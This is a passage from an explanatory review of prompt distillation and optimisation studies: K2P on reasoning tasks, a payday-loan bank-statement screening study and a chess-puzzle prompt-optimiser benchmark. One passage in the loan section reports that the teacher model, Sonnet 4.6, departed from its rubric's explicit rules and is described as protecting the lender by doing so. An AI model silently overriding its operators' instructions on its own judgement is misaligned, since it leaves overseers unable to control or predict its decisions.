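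### What K2P gained

The Georgia researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, as the teacher. The students were Qwen3.5-0.8B, from the same family, and Ministral-3-3B, from the French company Mistral. All three are small enough for a bank to run on its own machines.

The four tasks were:

- tracking who holds what after a series of swaps (510 test questions)
- reasoning about the positions and number of coloured objects (1,000)
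- school mathematics with tables, from a dataset called TabMWP (1,000)
- QuaRTz, which gives a background paragraph and a question with two possible answers about how one quantity affects another (784)

All have definite answers, but none requires the student to weigh several criteria to judge a case, as loan screening does. The researchers built each prompt three times with different random choices and averaged the results. They also gave 240 labelled questions to GEPA and to the rule-list method of Badhe and Shah. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, in percent.

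| Student and task | Zero-shot | Rule list, with labels | GEPA, with labels | K2P, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, swaps | 21.2 | 49.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| Qwen, coloured objects | 49.0 | 43.7 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen, tables | 65.9 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen, QuaRTz | 82.5 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| Ministral, swaps | 78.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| Ministral, coloured objects | 69.1 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
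| Ministral, tables | 59.5 | 55.3 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Ministral, QuaRTz | 85.2 | 85.9 | 90.8 | 91.5 |

K2P beat the zero-shot prompt in seven of the eight settings, often by a lot. On the swap questions, Qwen went from roughly the level of guessing to 89.2%. The exception was Qwen on QuaRTz, where K2P scored about a point lower. Qwen's gain on tables is uncertain. The three runs scored 65.4%, 66.3% and 74.4%, against 65.9% for the zero-shot prompt, so the whole gain came from one run. K2P never puts the zero-shot prompt in the archive, so the program can't fall back on it when the teacher's prompts are worse. Adding it would take one more pass through the reserved questions.

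On average, K2P scored only 0.48 points below GEPA, so having 240 labels helped very little. The main reason is probably that the teacher answered 94% to 99% of the test questions correctly, depending on the task, so its answers were nearly as good as labels.

Other label-free methods ask a model to judge which of two outputs is better. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) does this with outputs that a model gives to the same input under different prompts. In the Georgia researchers' tests, K2P beat SPO, a similar judging method, in all eight settings, by 9.1 points on average. However, SPO judged its prompts on only three questions per run, so the gap may be due more to the small number of questions than to the judging.

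Most of K2P's improvement on the harder settings came from revision. For Ministral on tables, the prompt chosen from the original eight using the reserved questions scored 61.7%, barely above zero-shot. Revision raised the score to 90.8%. The researchers also ran a version in which the teacher, instead of revising, wrote four more prompts from source questions without seeing the student's answers. Revision scored 9.28 points higher on average. Where the original prompts were already good, as with Ministral on the swaps and both students on QuaRTz, revision added nothing.

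The teacher's worked solutions also helped, but unevenly. When the teacher saw only final answers, the average score was 3.53 points lower. Nearly all of the drop came from two settings, Ministral on tables (15.3 points) and Qwen on coloured objects (9.6 points). In three of the other six, scores were very slightly higher without the solutions.

A prompt can also raise a score just by getting the student to finish with an answer the program can read. This was a minor factor in the largest case, a run with Ministral on tables. K2P got 88 more questions right than the version without solutions, and 76 of those came from questions on which both versions gave a readable answer.

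### How well agreement picked the winner

The researchers used the test labels to check whether the prompt that agreed most with the teacher on the test questions was also the most accurate. It was in 23 of the 24 archives. In the other, from one QuaRTz run with Ministral, it was 1.02 points less accurate than the best prompt.

On QuaRTz, though, the models did share mistakes. The teacher was right on 94.1% of the test questions, and the best archived prompts for Ministral averaged 92.1%. If the teacher's mistakes were random, the formula would put agreement at no more than 87%, but the final search prompts reached 93.2% agreement. Ministral must therefore have repeated roughly half or more of the teacher's mistakes, even though the two models come from different companies.

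The ranking held because Ministral seems to have made most of those mistakes under every prompt, which raised all the agreement scores together. The 2s limit also kept the possible error small, since agreement with a 99% accurate teacher can misstate a comparison by at most two points.

The contract questions would be a harder test. Without labels, the teacher scored only 0.77 on them, and many of its mistakes came from guessing the wrong convention for a whole type of clause. A prompt that taught the student such a convention would raise its agreement with the teacher but lower its accuracy on the same cases. The result of 23 out of 24 therefore applies to tasks that the teacher can already do.

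In actual use, the program has only the 80 reserved questions for choosing a prompt. It picked the most accurate prompt in 12 of the 24 archives and lost between 0.8 and 3.3 points in the other 12, for an average loss of 1.08 points. Choosing by agreement on the much larger test sets would have found the best prompt in those other 12 archives, so the small sample was probably the main cause of the losses. With only 20 reserved questions, the average loss was 3.11 points.

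These losses are much smaller than the proven limit. When the program chooses among K prompts using n independent questions, the expected loss of agreement from that choice is provably at most √(ln K / 2n). For 12 prompts and 80 questions, this limit is about 12.5 points, and lowering it to one point would take about 12,400 questions. The formula covers the worst case, so the measured losses are a better guide, but they come from only four tasks.

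### What the prompts broke

The rule lists did the most harm. On the table questions, they cut Qwen's accuracy from 65.9% to an average of 34.9%, with the three runs scoring 53.2%, 39.2% and 12.3%. On the swap questions, they raised Qwen's average, but the runs ranged from 22.2% to 79.6%. For Ministral, the rule lists gave the best result of any method on the swap questions.

The easy explanation is that a very small model can't follow a long list of rules. There is good evidence that rules interfere with each other. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini lists of simple word replacements to apply to a text, and it could handle about 37 before its success rate fell below 95%. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote a short essay under many rules at once, and once the list reached 80 rules, none of them ever followed all of it.

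But length can't explain Qwen's trouble with tables. In the one run for which the Georgia researchers list prompt lengths, the harmful rule list had only 156 tokens. Qwen scored 65.4% with K2P's 183-token prompt and 72.2% with a 1,145-token prompt written by a version of GEPA that used the teacher's answers. So the content of the list matters more than its size, at least at these lengths.

Too little data may be part of the reason. Badhe and Shah drew their contract rules from thousands of cases. The method here had only 80, and its clustering step still discarded any rule without several close matches. Few rules can pass that step, and those that do may suit only some of the questions. Unfinished answers are also marked wrong, so a list that made the student's working too long and rambling to finish would lower its score even if its arithmetic were sound. An office with a few hundred labels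 and a model this small should not expect the results of the contract study.

K2P's revisions could be just as harmful. One revision for Qwen on tables fixed 59 answers and broke 494. The program rejected it because agreement on the search questions had fallen by 50 points. Without that test, the student would have received a prompt that looked like an improvement but made it far worse.

A revised prompt can correct the student's answer and still introduce new errors in its reasoning. In one run on the swap questions, a typical mistake was losing track of the partners halfway through. In one question, Alice, Bob and three other dancers each start with a partner, and pairs of them trade partners five times. Qwen updated the first two trades correctly, missed the third and fifth, and answered that Alice ended up with Ophelia, her original partner. The teacher's revision told Qwen to look up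 each person's current partner in a running list and write down both people's new partners after every swap. Under the new prompt, Qwen followed all five trades and correctly answered Melissa. It then checked its work backwards, as instructed, and made false statements about who had which partner.

Over the 510 test questions, that revision fixed 103 errors and introduced 38, for a net gain of 12.75 points. The next revision fixed 46 and introduced 26. The one after that fixed 32 and introduced 43, but it raised the student's agreement with the teacher on the search questions by more than six points, and it was then selected as the final prompt using the reserved questions. This left the student 2.2 points less accurate than the previous prompt would have. Across all 24 runs, six of the 27 revisions that replaced the current prompt lowered test accuracy.

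The researchers could count these losses only because they had test labels. An office without labels has only the agreement score, but it can compare two prompts more reliably without labeling every question. Only the questions where the prompts produce different answers can affect which is more accurate, so a person can check just those and choose between the prompts without relying on the teacher.

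## Bank-statement screening: a checklist that moved the scores but not the ranking

*Distillation by Prompt* (Pawelek, 2026) tested a checklist drawn from the teacher's output on loan applications that human underwriters had already decided. The checklist doubled the share of applications on which the student gave exactly the teacher's score. But the student got no better at scoring approved applicants above declined ones, which it had already done as well as the teacher without the checklist. An office that has only its teacher's answers can measure the rise in agreement, but not whether the decisions improved.

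### The task and the two models

Pawelek runs technology in a heavily regulated financial business and does doctoral research at Mississippi State University. The loans in the study average about $650, and borrowers repay them in about 11 fortnightly instalments. The lender pulls each applicant's bank records, which hold 50 to 750 transactions. A model has to judge whether the deposits are wages or loans from other lenders, whether enough money comes in to cover the repayments, and whether there are signs of trouble such as gambling. It lists its evidence and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more confidence in the applicant.

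Before the model receives a case, an ordinary program calculates about 25 figures, such as balances and the regularity of income, and strips personal identifiers from the transactions. The live system sent the result, with a rubric, to Anthropic's hosted model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which became the teacher. To choose the student, Pawelek tested seven open-weight models on one difficult account, which had 756 transactions in 134 days and loans from at least seven short-term lenders. Only Google's Gemma identified the cycle of borrowing. It was also the fastest and fitted on a single consumer graphics card. One account is weak evidence for choosing a model, but the later results suggest that Gemma was a sound choice.

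The rubric drew on the lender's records of 45,983 past loans. Most of the usual warning signs had little to do with whether a loan lost money. The correlation with unprofitable loans was −0.016 for bounced payments and −0.019 for time spent with a negative balance, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. The strongest signal, the number of income deposits, reached only −0.226. Nearly everyone who applies for such a loan is short of money, so signs of it don't separate good borrowers from bad ones.

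### Five steps and five checks

The method needs no labels:

1. Run both models on the same applications with the same rubric, and save their scores and reasons.
2. Find the applications on which the scores are more than two points apart.
3. List the patterns that the teacher mentioned and the student didn't, and group the ones that recur.
4. Write each group as a mandatory check, with specific things to look for and a rule about the score, and add the checks to the student's rubric.
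5. Run the student again, and keep the new rubric if it reaches the target.

Pawelek developed the checklist on 68 applications. The student had to go through five checks before it could give any score above 5:

- **Income legitimacy:** do the deposits come from lending companies instead of employers?
- **Salary plausibility:** does the declared salary fit the size and timing of the deposits?
- **Gambling:** are there payments to named betting platforms, or other descriptions that suggest betting?
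- **Concurrent lenders:** how many different lenders appear? Five or more means a score of 3 or lower.
- **Pass-through:** does a lot of money move through an account whose average balance is close to zero?

All five are reasons to lower a score, so they will bring the scores of a student that is too generous closer to those of a stricter teacher, whether or not the student was already detecting these problems.

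The loan records also give some reason to doubt the check on lenders. The number of payday loans in the previous 90 days had a correlation of −0.148 with unprofitable loans, so borrowers with more of them were slightly less likely to lose the lender money. The check may still be right, because the records cover only people who got a loan, and a count of payday loans isn't the same as having five lenders at once. But the five steps compare the student only with the teacher, so they would pass the teacher's opinion of payday borrowers on to the student even if it were wrong.

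### Agreement and AUC

Pawelek measured agreement by counting exact matches and scores within two points of each other, and by calculating the bias, the average of the student's score minus the teacher's over all applications.

The other measure, AUC, ignores the teacher and uses the labels. Pick one approved applicant and one declined applicant at random. AUC is the chance that the approved one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

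AUC = (pairs in which the approved applicant scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (approved applicants × declined applicants)

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen approved applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen declined one. A model that scores every approved applicant above every declined one gets 1, and one that scores at random gets about 0.5. The curve plots the share of approved applicants who would pass against the share of declined applicants who would pass, at every possible cut-off.

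Here is a small invented example with two approved and three declined applicants.

| Applicant | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Approved | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Declined | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Declined | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Declined | 1 | 4 | 3 |

There are six pairs of an approved and a declined applicant. The teacher's 6 is higher than all three declined scores, and its 4 is higher than the 2 and the 1 but lower than the 5, so its AUC is 5/6. Student A adds 3 to every teacher score, so it is never within two points of the teacher, but it orders all six pairs the same way and its AUC is also 5/6. Student B is always within two points of the teacher, but it gets one pair right, ties two and gets three wrong. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 2/6, which is worse than chance.

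Changing the scores doesn't change the AUC if they stay in the same order and no two are merged. Pawelek confirmed this on 12,884 applications from the live system, where the AUC was 0.645 whether the scores were left raw, increased by 2 or squared. Merging scores lowers the AUC. It fell to 0.601 when the 0 to 10 scale was reduced to three bands, and to 0.571 when it was reduced to pass or fail at 5.

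Whole-number scores from 0 to 10 already produce many ties. Of the nearly 35 million pairs in those applications, 22.4% were tied, so even a model that ordered every other pair correctly would have reached only 0.888. Pawelek recommends asking for a continuous score, but changing the scale can have other effects. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models matched human raters best on a 0 to 5 scale and worst on 0 to 10. The paper compared agreement, so it doesn't show which scale ranks best, but it is a reason to test a new scale before adopting it.

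### The result

The main test used 140 applications with a final decision, 37 of them approved.

| | Same score as teacher | Within two points | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, original rubric | 25% | 74% | +1.36 | 0.743 |
| Student, with checklist | 50% | 91% | −0.34 | 0.708 |
| Teacher | | | | 0.742 |

The last column shows that the student ranked the applicants nearly as well as the teacher even with the original rubric, though it mostly gave scores of 7 and 8 where the teacher gave 2 and 3. The checklist lowered the student's scores to the teacher's level. Agreement rose as a result, but there had been almost no gap in ranking to close.

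Pawelek first assumed that the student was missing patterns the teacher saw, but now thinks the student may have seen the same patterns and scored them more leniently. Comparing the evidence each model listed for each application would help decide between these explanations, but Pawelek leaves that to later work. Agreement was a good guide for the reasoning questions in the previous section because a match usually meant that both models had the right answer, but a score of 7 isn't right or wrong in that way.

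### What 140 applications can show

To see how much of the drop in AUC could be luck, Pawelek repeatedly drew 140 applications at random from the original 140, allowing repeats, and calculated both versions' AUC on each draw. The middle 95% of the differences ran from −0.102 to +0.033. Using the same draw for both versions matters because some applications are harder than others.

The checklist is unlikely to have raised the AUC by more than about 0.03. A bigger sample might still find a small gain, but it might equally find real harm. The AUC fell by 0.034 here, which amounts to about 130 of the 3,811 pairs, and the interval extends to a fall three times as large. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a guide for scientists, warns against reading such a result as proof that there is no difference. It is better to test whether any difference is too small to matter. A lender could decide beforehand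 that a drop of 0.05 would be unacceptable and then collect enough cases to rule it out, but these 140 are too few. The near-tie between student and teacher, 0.743 and 0.742, deserves the same caution, since each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction.

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends testing medical prediction models on at least 100 events, and ideally 200, where an event is the outcome the model predicts. Here the event is an approval, and this test had 37. At the same approval rate, 100 approvals would take about 380 applications. A lender can reach 100 with fewer applications by deliberately including more approved ones, because AUC compares approved with declined applicants and doesn't depend on the ratio between them.

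The test also covers only one product in one region, and the student was a slightly different generation of Gemma from the one Pawelek used to write the checklist. Exact agreement rose from 22% to 46% on the 68 original applications and from 25% to 50% here, so the change of model probably made little difference to agreement. It is harder to know whether it affected the ranking.

### Underwriters' decisions as labels

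The labels also have problems. "Approved" means that an underwriter passed the application, the applicant accepted the loan and the lender paid it out. Every other closed application counts as "declined", including those that failed for operational reasons or because the applicant dropped out. An excellent applicant who found a cheaper loan elsewhere is therefore labeled "declined", and a model is penalized for giving that person a 9.

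The underwriters also used credit scores and employment checks that the models weren't given, so a perfect AUC was not achievable. Flagging a real risk that the underwriters had missed would lower a model's AUC. The live system also included scores from Sonnet 4.6, the teacher. If the underwriters saw them, those scores may have influenced some decisions, which would inflate the teacher's AUC.

Repayment would be a better label, but it is known only for applicants who got a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy across all applicants. Often, most applicants have no repayment outcome. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the American lender LendingClub, with 53,367 loans, 8,644 of which defaulted,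 and 337,277 rejected applications, whose outcomes cannot be known. In Pawelek's data, about 70% of applicants have no loan and therefore no repayment outcome.

The lender knew which of its older loans had made money, so it could have checked whether either model scored those above the ones that lost money. This partial test would have left out the declined applicants, but it would at least have measured something other than agreement with the underwriters.

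### Why a shared scale is still useful

A lender's software acts on fixed score thresholds. Pawelek reports that the live system's cut-off let through 24.2% of the applicants who went on to get a loan and 10.0% of the others. If the lender swapped in a student that gives 7s and 8s to people the teacher gives 2s and 3s, far more applicants would pass, even with the same ranking. Alerts and automatic rules set for the teacher's scores would also go wrong. A student on the teacher's scale can take over without anyone resetting the cut-off, alerts or rules.

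Models differ a great deal in how strictly they score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Each model's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, so all 12 ranked the essays about equally well, but their average marks were up to 219 points apart. Sonnet 4.6, the teacher in the loan study, was the strictest, at 189 points below the human average. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the marks by 133 points, so a school that upgraded its model would have seen its pupils appear to get much worse.

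This can cause many wrong pass/fail decisions. With the pass mark at 600, one of Amazon's cheaper models failed essays that human markers had passed in 56% of all cases. Sunkavalli then calculated the average difference between the model's scores and the human marks on 100 essays, and adjusted the model's scores on the rest by that amount. Wrongly failed essays fell to 10% of the total, but 16% were now wrongly passed.

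A lender could correct the student's scores in the same way. Subtracting a constant would bring them closer to the teacher's scale without the risk to AUC that comes with a new prompt, because it can't change the ranking. Pawelek doesn't compare the checklist with this simpler fix. Subtraction is limited because it shifts every score by the same amount, and in Sunkavalli's test it lowered the typical error only from 191 points to 160. A checklist can change the score of one application and not another, but the AUC doesn't show that those individual changes were improvements. A lender that only needs matching scales should therefore try the subtraction first.

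### The fault in the rubric

The rubric that teacher and student shared marked several factors as "NOT predictive (do not penalize)", including bounced payments, frequent negative balances and irregular income. It also described a falling balance as a good sign. These findings came from the loan records, but Pawelek had measured each factor by itself, and the rubric presented the results as unconditional rules.

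To see what can go wrong, suppose a lender has 400 past borrowers, half living on wages and half on other loans. In each half, 100 have bounced payments and 100 have none.

| | With bounced payments | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Living on wages | 80 of 100 repaid | 70 of 100 repaid |
| Living on other loans | 40 of 100 repaid | 50 of 100 repaid |
| All borrowers | 120 of 200 repaid | 120 of 200 repaid |

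Overall, the correlation between bounced payments and the outcome is exactly zero, but among people living on other loans, bounced payments are a bad sign. A model that must never penalise bounced payments will miss this.

The rubric had another mistake of this kind. Models had to centre their scores on 6 or 7 because about 60% of loans made money. But that 60% covered only people the underwriters had already chosen, and only 29.7% of applicants get a loan.

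Pawelek rewrote the findings so that they applied only to individual factors, and tried both versions on two newer models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. In the table, a reversal is a decision the new model would have changed, and it is justified if the final outcome supported the change. About 24% of reversals would have been justified by chance. Severe flags are warnings at the rubric's highest level.

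| Model and rubric | Reversals | Justified | Severe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, original | 24 | 25% | 10 |
| Sonnet 5, rewritten | 9 | 44% | 26 |
| GLM-5.2, original | 21 | 24% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, rewritten | 4 | 50% | 27 |

With the original rubric, both models changed decisions no better than chance and gave few severe warnings. With the rewritten one, they changed far fewer decisions and gave severe warnings more often. The percentages of justified changes look more impressive than they are because the counts are small. GLM-5.2's 50%, for example, is two of four changes. The clearer improvement is the drop in unjustified changes, from 18 to 5 for Sonnet 5 and from 16 to 2 for GLM-5.2. Justified changes also fell, from 6 to 4 for Sonnet 5 and from 5 to 2 for GLM-5.2.

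The older Sonnet 4.6's severe flags went from 123 to 124, and none of its decisions changed. It had already been departing from the rubric. It gave near-zero balances the most severe flag, which the rubric forbade, and its scores averaged 2.95 when they should have centred on 6 or 7. These departures protected the lender from the rubric's mistakes.

The newer models are not weaker in general. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Sonnet 5*, the model beats Sonnet 4.6 at every effort level on a web search test. But it follows instructions more literally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* gives the example of a code review in which the model is told to report only serious problems. It may find just as many bugs as before but leave out the minor ones, so its score for finding bugs falls although its ability has improved. Anthropic advises stating exactly how far each instruction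 applies.

Sonnet 4.6 does follow bad instructions in some tasks. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Sonnet 4.6 and the earlier GLM-5, faulty programs along with a wrong explanation of the fault. When asked separately whether the explanation was right, the models mostly recognised that it was wrong. When asked to repair the program, they followed it anyway and made more errors. This suggests that a lender could catch bad rules by asking a strong model whether each rule in the rubric is sound before asking any model to apply it. A misread statistic may be harder to spot than a wrongly located bug, so a person who knows the data should read the rules as well.

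Pawelek argues that comparing a student with its teacher cannot expose a fault like this, because both work from the same rubric. Models share errors when they grade by a rubric, as they did on the reasoning questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several models the same criteria for grading texts and dialogues. On every set of graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Where a specialised grading model was most confident but wrong, 96% of the verdicts from ordinary language models repeated its mistake, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

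In the loan study, however, the teacher was not following part of the rubric. The student's scores of 7 and 8 were much closer to the required 6 or 7 than the teacher's 2s and 3s. Much of the student's apparent optimism may therefore have come from following the rubric, in which case the checklist taught it to override the rubric as the teacher did. The teacher's error would have been visible in the disagreement, but the method's third step, which lists what the student missed, treated the disagreement as the student's weakness. Before writing a checklist, someone should check which model is following the instructions.

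The study's claim that the rubric was the largest source of error is stronger than its figures support. For Sonnet 4.6, the rewritten rubric raised the AUC from 0.619 to 0.643, but the interval for that change, −0.051 to +0.096, includes zero. For the newer models, the evidence is a few changed decisions.

### The best of three rubrics

Pawelek also compared three versions of the rubric on a sample of 50 applications. The best of them, used with Sonnet 5, had an AUC 0.127 higher than that of the system in use. On 100 new applications, the lead was 0.027, with an interval from −0.062 to +0.114. Sonnet 5's AUC hardly changed between the two samples, from 0.748 to 0.737, while that of the system in use went from 0.621 to 0.710.

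The likely reason is the length of the bank statements. In the live system, the AUC was 0.728 for the shortest quarter of the statements and 0.614 for the longest. Pawelek had once mistaken this effect for damage from a change to the rubric. An earlier version of the software cut off the model's answers when they grew too long, and those cases dropped out of the test as unreadable. When the lender raised the limit, the test included the long, difficult statements for the first time, and the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.644.

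The best of the three rubrics probably owed part of its lead to luck, like a K2P prompt that happened to suit its 80 search questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The interval for the 0.127 lead implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.08. If all three rubrics had been exactly as good as the system in use, with independent errors of that size, the best would still have appeared to lead by about 0.07 on average, because the largest of three random draws lies about 0.85 standard errors above the mean. The errors were not fully independent, because all three rubrics were compared with the same system on the same applications, so the average lead from luck was probably smaller.

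This can happen even without training, if the best prompt is chosen and scored on the same labelled cases (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026). It gets worse when a program tries many prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping any version that did better on a fixed set of cases. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out cases when the set had 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The optimiser GEPA had the same problem. On sorting bank customers' questions by topic, its measured gain with 16 cases was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

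The remedy is to score both the old prompt and the new one on held-out cases. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 such cases were enough to remove the exaggeration on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. Hu and Tang calculate that detecting a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred cases.

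## Chess moves: automatic prompt search and whether a prompt suits another model

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* measured how much automatic prompt search helps on cases the search never used, testing six optimisers on eight student models. When an optimiser needed a model to write or revise instructions, it used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a plain one-line instruction, this teacher solved 55.4% of the test puzzles and the students solved between 5.8% and 31.9%, so a better prompt had plenty of room to help.

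### A choice from a list of legal moves

The researchers took 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and used half to tune prompts and half to test them. Each puzzle asks for one to five moves. For every move, the model gets the position as a line of text, the side to play and a list of all legal moves, and must pick one. The right answer is known in advance and a program can check it instantly, so the labels are not in doubt as they were in the loan study.

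A puzzle counts as solved only if the model gets every move right. A model that finds the right move 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would solve about 8% of five-move puzzles (0.6⁵).

Every optimiser started from the same prompt: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." One of the students, Jev 1.13, selects from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make an illegal move.

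### How GEPA and SIMBA search

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that learns from written accounts of what went wrong. It splits its labelled cases in two, one part for finding failures and one for comparing prompts, and keeps a pool of prompts that begins with the plain one. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the student with that prompt on a few cases for finding failures (three, in the chess study). Record its answers, its reasoning, its scores and a comment on each answer.
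3. Give the record to the teacher, which works out what in the prompt may have caused the failures and rewrites it.
4. Run the student on the same few cases with the new prompt, and discard the prompt if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, run the new prompt on all the comparison cases and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the comparison cases. In the chess study, a program wrote the comments. It sorted bad answers into unreadable, illegal, and legal but wrong, and added advice, such as looking again at checks and captures.

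GEPA sometimes revises a prompt other than its best one. Suppose prompt A solves 60 of 100 comparison cases and prompt B solves 40, but ten of B's are cases that A misses. A program that always revises the leader would never return to B and would lose whatever B got right about those ten cases. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one case, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and is more likely to revise those that lead on more cases. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. The average score rose by 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and by 6.1 points when the program always revised the leader.

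SIMBA comes with DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models. It concentrates on cases that the student sometimes gets right:

1. The student tries each of 32 labelled cases six times, with some random variation and with different prompts from the pool.
2. The program ranks the cases by the gap between the best and the worst attempt.
3. For each case near the top, it copies a prompt from the pool and adds either a successful attempt, as an example output, or a rule that a model writes by comparing a good attempt with a bad one. It chooses between the two at random, and may drop an older example.
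4. It tests up to seven of these new prompts on the same 32 cases and adds them to the pool.

After eight rounds, SIMBA runs the original prompt and a selection of the round winners on all the training cases and returns the best. The ranking makes sense because the student has no room to improve on a case it always solves, and a case it never solves may be too hard for it. A case it solves in two attempts out of six is within its ability, and a hint might help it solve that case reliably.

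The other four are simpler. COPRO has the teacher write many versions of the instruction and keeps the ones that score best. BootstrapFewShot keeps the instruction unchanged and adds examples from cases the student answered correctly. BootstrapRandomSearch does the same but tries several random sets of examples and keeps the best set. MIPROv2 has the teacher propose instructions, gathers examples, and uses past scores to decide which combinations of instructions and examples to try next.

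### Gains for half the students

The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Student | Plain prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | 5.0 (two tied) |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | 7.7 (COPRO) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) | 8.2 (MIPROv2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) | 10.6 (MIPROv2) |
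| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) | 14.5 (MIPROv2) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | 27.0 (GEPA) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 (prompt unchanged) | 23.2 (BootstrapFewShot) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | 28.9 (BootstrapFewShot) |

Four of the eight student models, Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite, improved significantly over the plain prompt. Flash Lite solved about 42 more of the 559 puzzles, while Qwen and DeepSeek each solved 10 or 11 more. The researchers made 43 comparisons with the plain prompt and didn't correct for the number of tests, so about two would have looked significant by chance. Fourteen did, so most of these gains are real. The table slightly overstates their size because it shows the best of six methods, chosen by its score on the test puzzles.

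None of the students came close to the teacher. Flash Lite closed about a quarter of the gap, and Qwen and DeepSeek about 4% each. The teacher wrote an average of 944 tokens per position, against about 15 for these three students, so part of its advantage probably comes from working through the position before it answers. It can't do that work in advance for a position it hasn't seen, just as it couldn't for the LogiQA questions. But long reasoning isn't enough by itself. Muse wrote more than 8,000 tokens per position and solved only 32% of the puzzles.

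The better prompt changed which cheap model was the best value. Flash Lite ranked behind Luna and Muse before the change and ahead of both after it, and with the plain prompt it cost about a tenth as much per position.

Luna's fall from 31.7% to 23.2% meant it solved about 48 fewer puzzles. BootstrapFewShot had added some 4,600 characters of solved positions to its prompt. Muse also did worse with this method, while Flash Lite gained six points. The examples contain only a position and a move, so they may have discouraged the long reasoning that Luna and Muse rely on. The researchers didn't test this explanation. BootstrapRandomSearch adds the same kind of example, but it compares its prompts with the original before returning one. In all three runs with Luna, it found nothing better and returned the plain prompt.

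A prompt that brings a real overall gain can still do worse on some questions. Qwen's best prompt made it slightly worse on puzzles rated between 1400 and 1600, a middling difficulty for human players. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used GPT-5 to tune prompts for two smaller OpenAI models and counted the answers that flipped between right and wrong on tests of law, general knowledge, mathematics, privacy and instruction following. In five of nine set-ups, the number of flips was at least five times the net change. In one, the score moved by a single question while as many as 17 answers changed. A bank that adopts a prompt for a two-point gain should therefore expect some customers to get a worse decision than before, and should check which ones.

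### Three solved positions

The largest gain came from a short prompt. SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, about 78% of them examples and 22% chess guidance. One of the three prompts was the original instruction followed by three solved positions, with no rules. Most of its text was lists of legal moves.

This student's improvement seems to have come from the examples. All four methods that added solved positions brought Flash Lite to between 32% and 34%, whether the prompt had 900 characters or 4,900. COPRO, which only rewrites instructions, reached 29%, and GEPA, whose prompts consist mainly of instructions, reached 27%.

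A model can't learn to play chess from three positions, so the examples probably helped it use ability it already had. They may have helped by improving its formatting, since Flash Lite gave an illegal or unreadable move in 4.9% of positions under the plain prompt. But in later games, it made such moves more often with the tuned prompt than with the plain one. The researchers never changed one part of a prompt while holding the rest fixed, as controlled tests of example outputs do, so their results can't show why the examples helped.

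GEPA's winning prompts were longer, at 2,100 to 3,600 characters. They told the student to consider forcing moves first (moves such as checks that leave the opponent few replies), specified the answer format and often gave the student a role. They worked best for Qwen, DeepSeek, Jev and Haiku. No winning prompt used all the kinds of content the researchers counted, and the most useful mix depended on the student.

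### Giving one student's prompt to another

To see whether the prompts contained general chess advice, the researchers took the best prompt tuned for each student and gave it, unchanged, to the others. Luna had no tuned prompt, so they tried seven prompts, each on the seven other students. Of the 49 pairings, 31 did better than with the plain prompt, 16 did worse and two did the same.

A prompt's gain on its own student was a poor predictor of its effect on other models. Flash Lite's prompt had the largest gain on its own student but lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. With it, DeepSeek scored 17.6%, compared with an average of 16.3% with the best method tuned on DeepSeek itself. This may be because Jev can only choose from the list, so an optimiser has no formatting habits to correct and can improve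 its score only by improving its choice of move.

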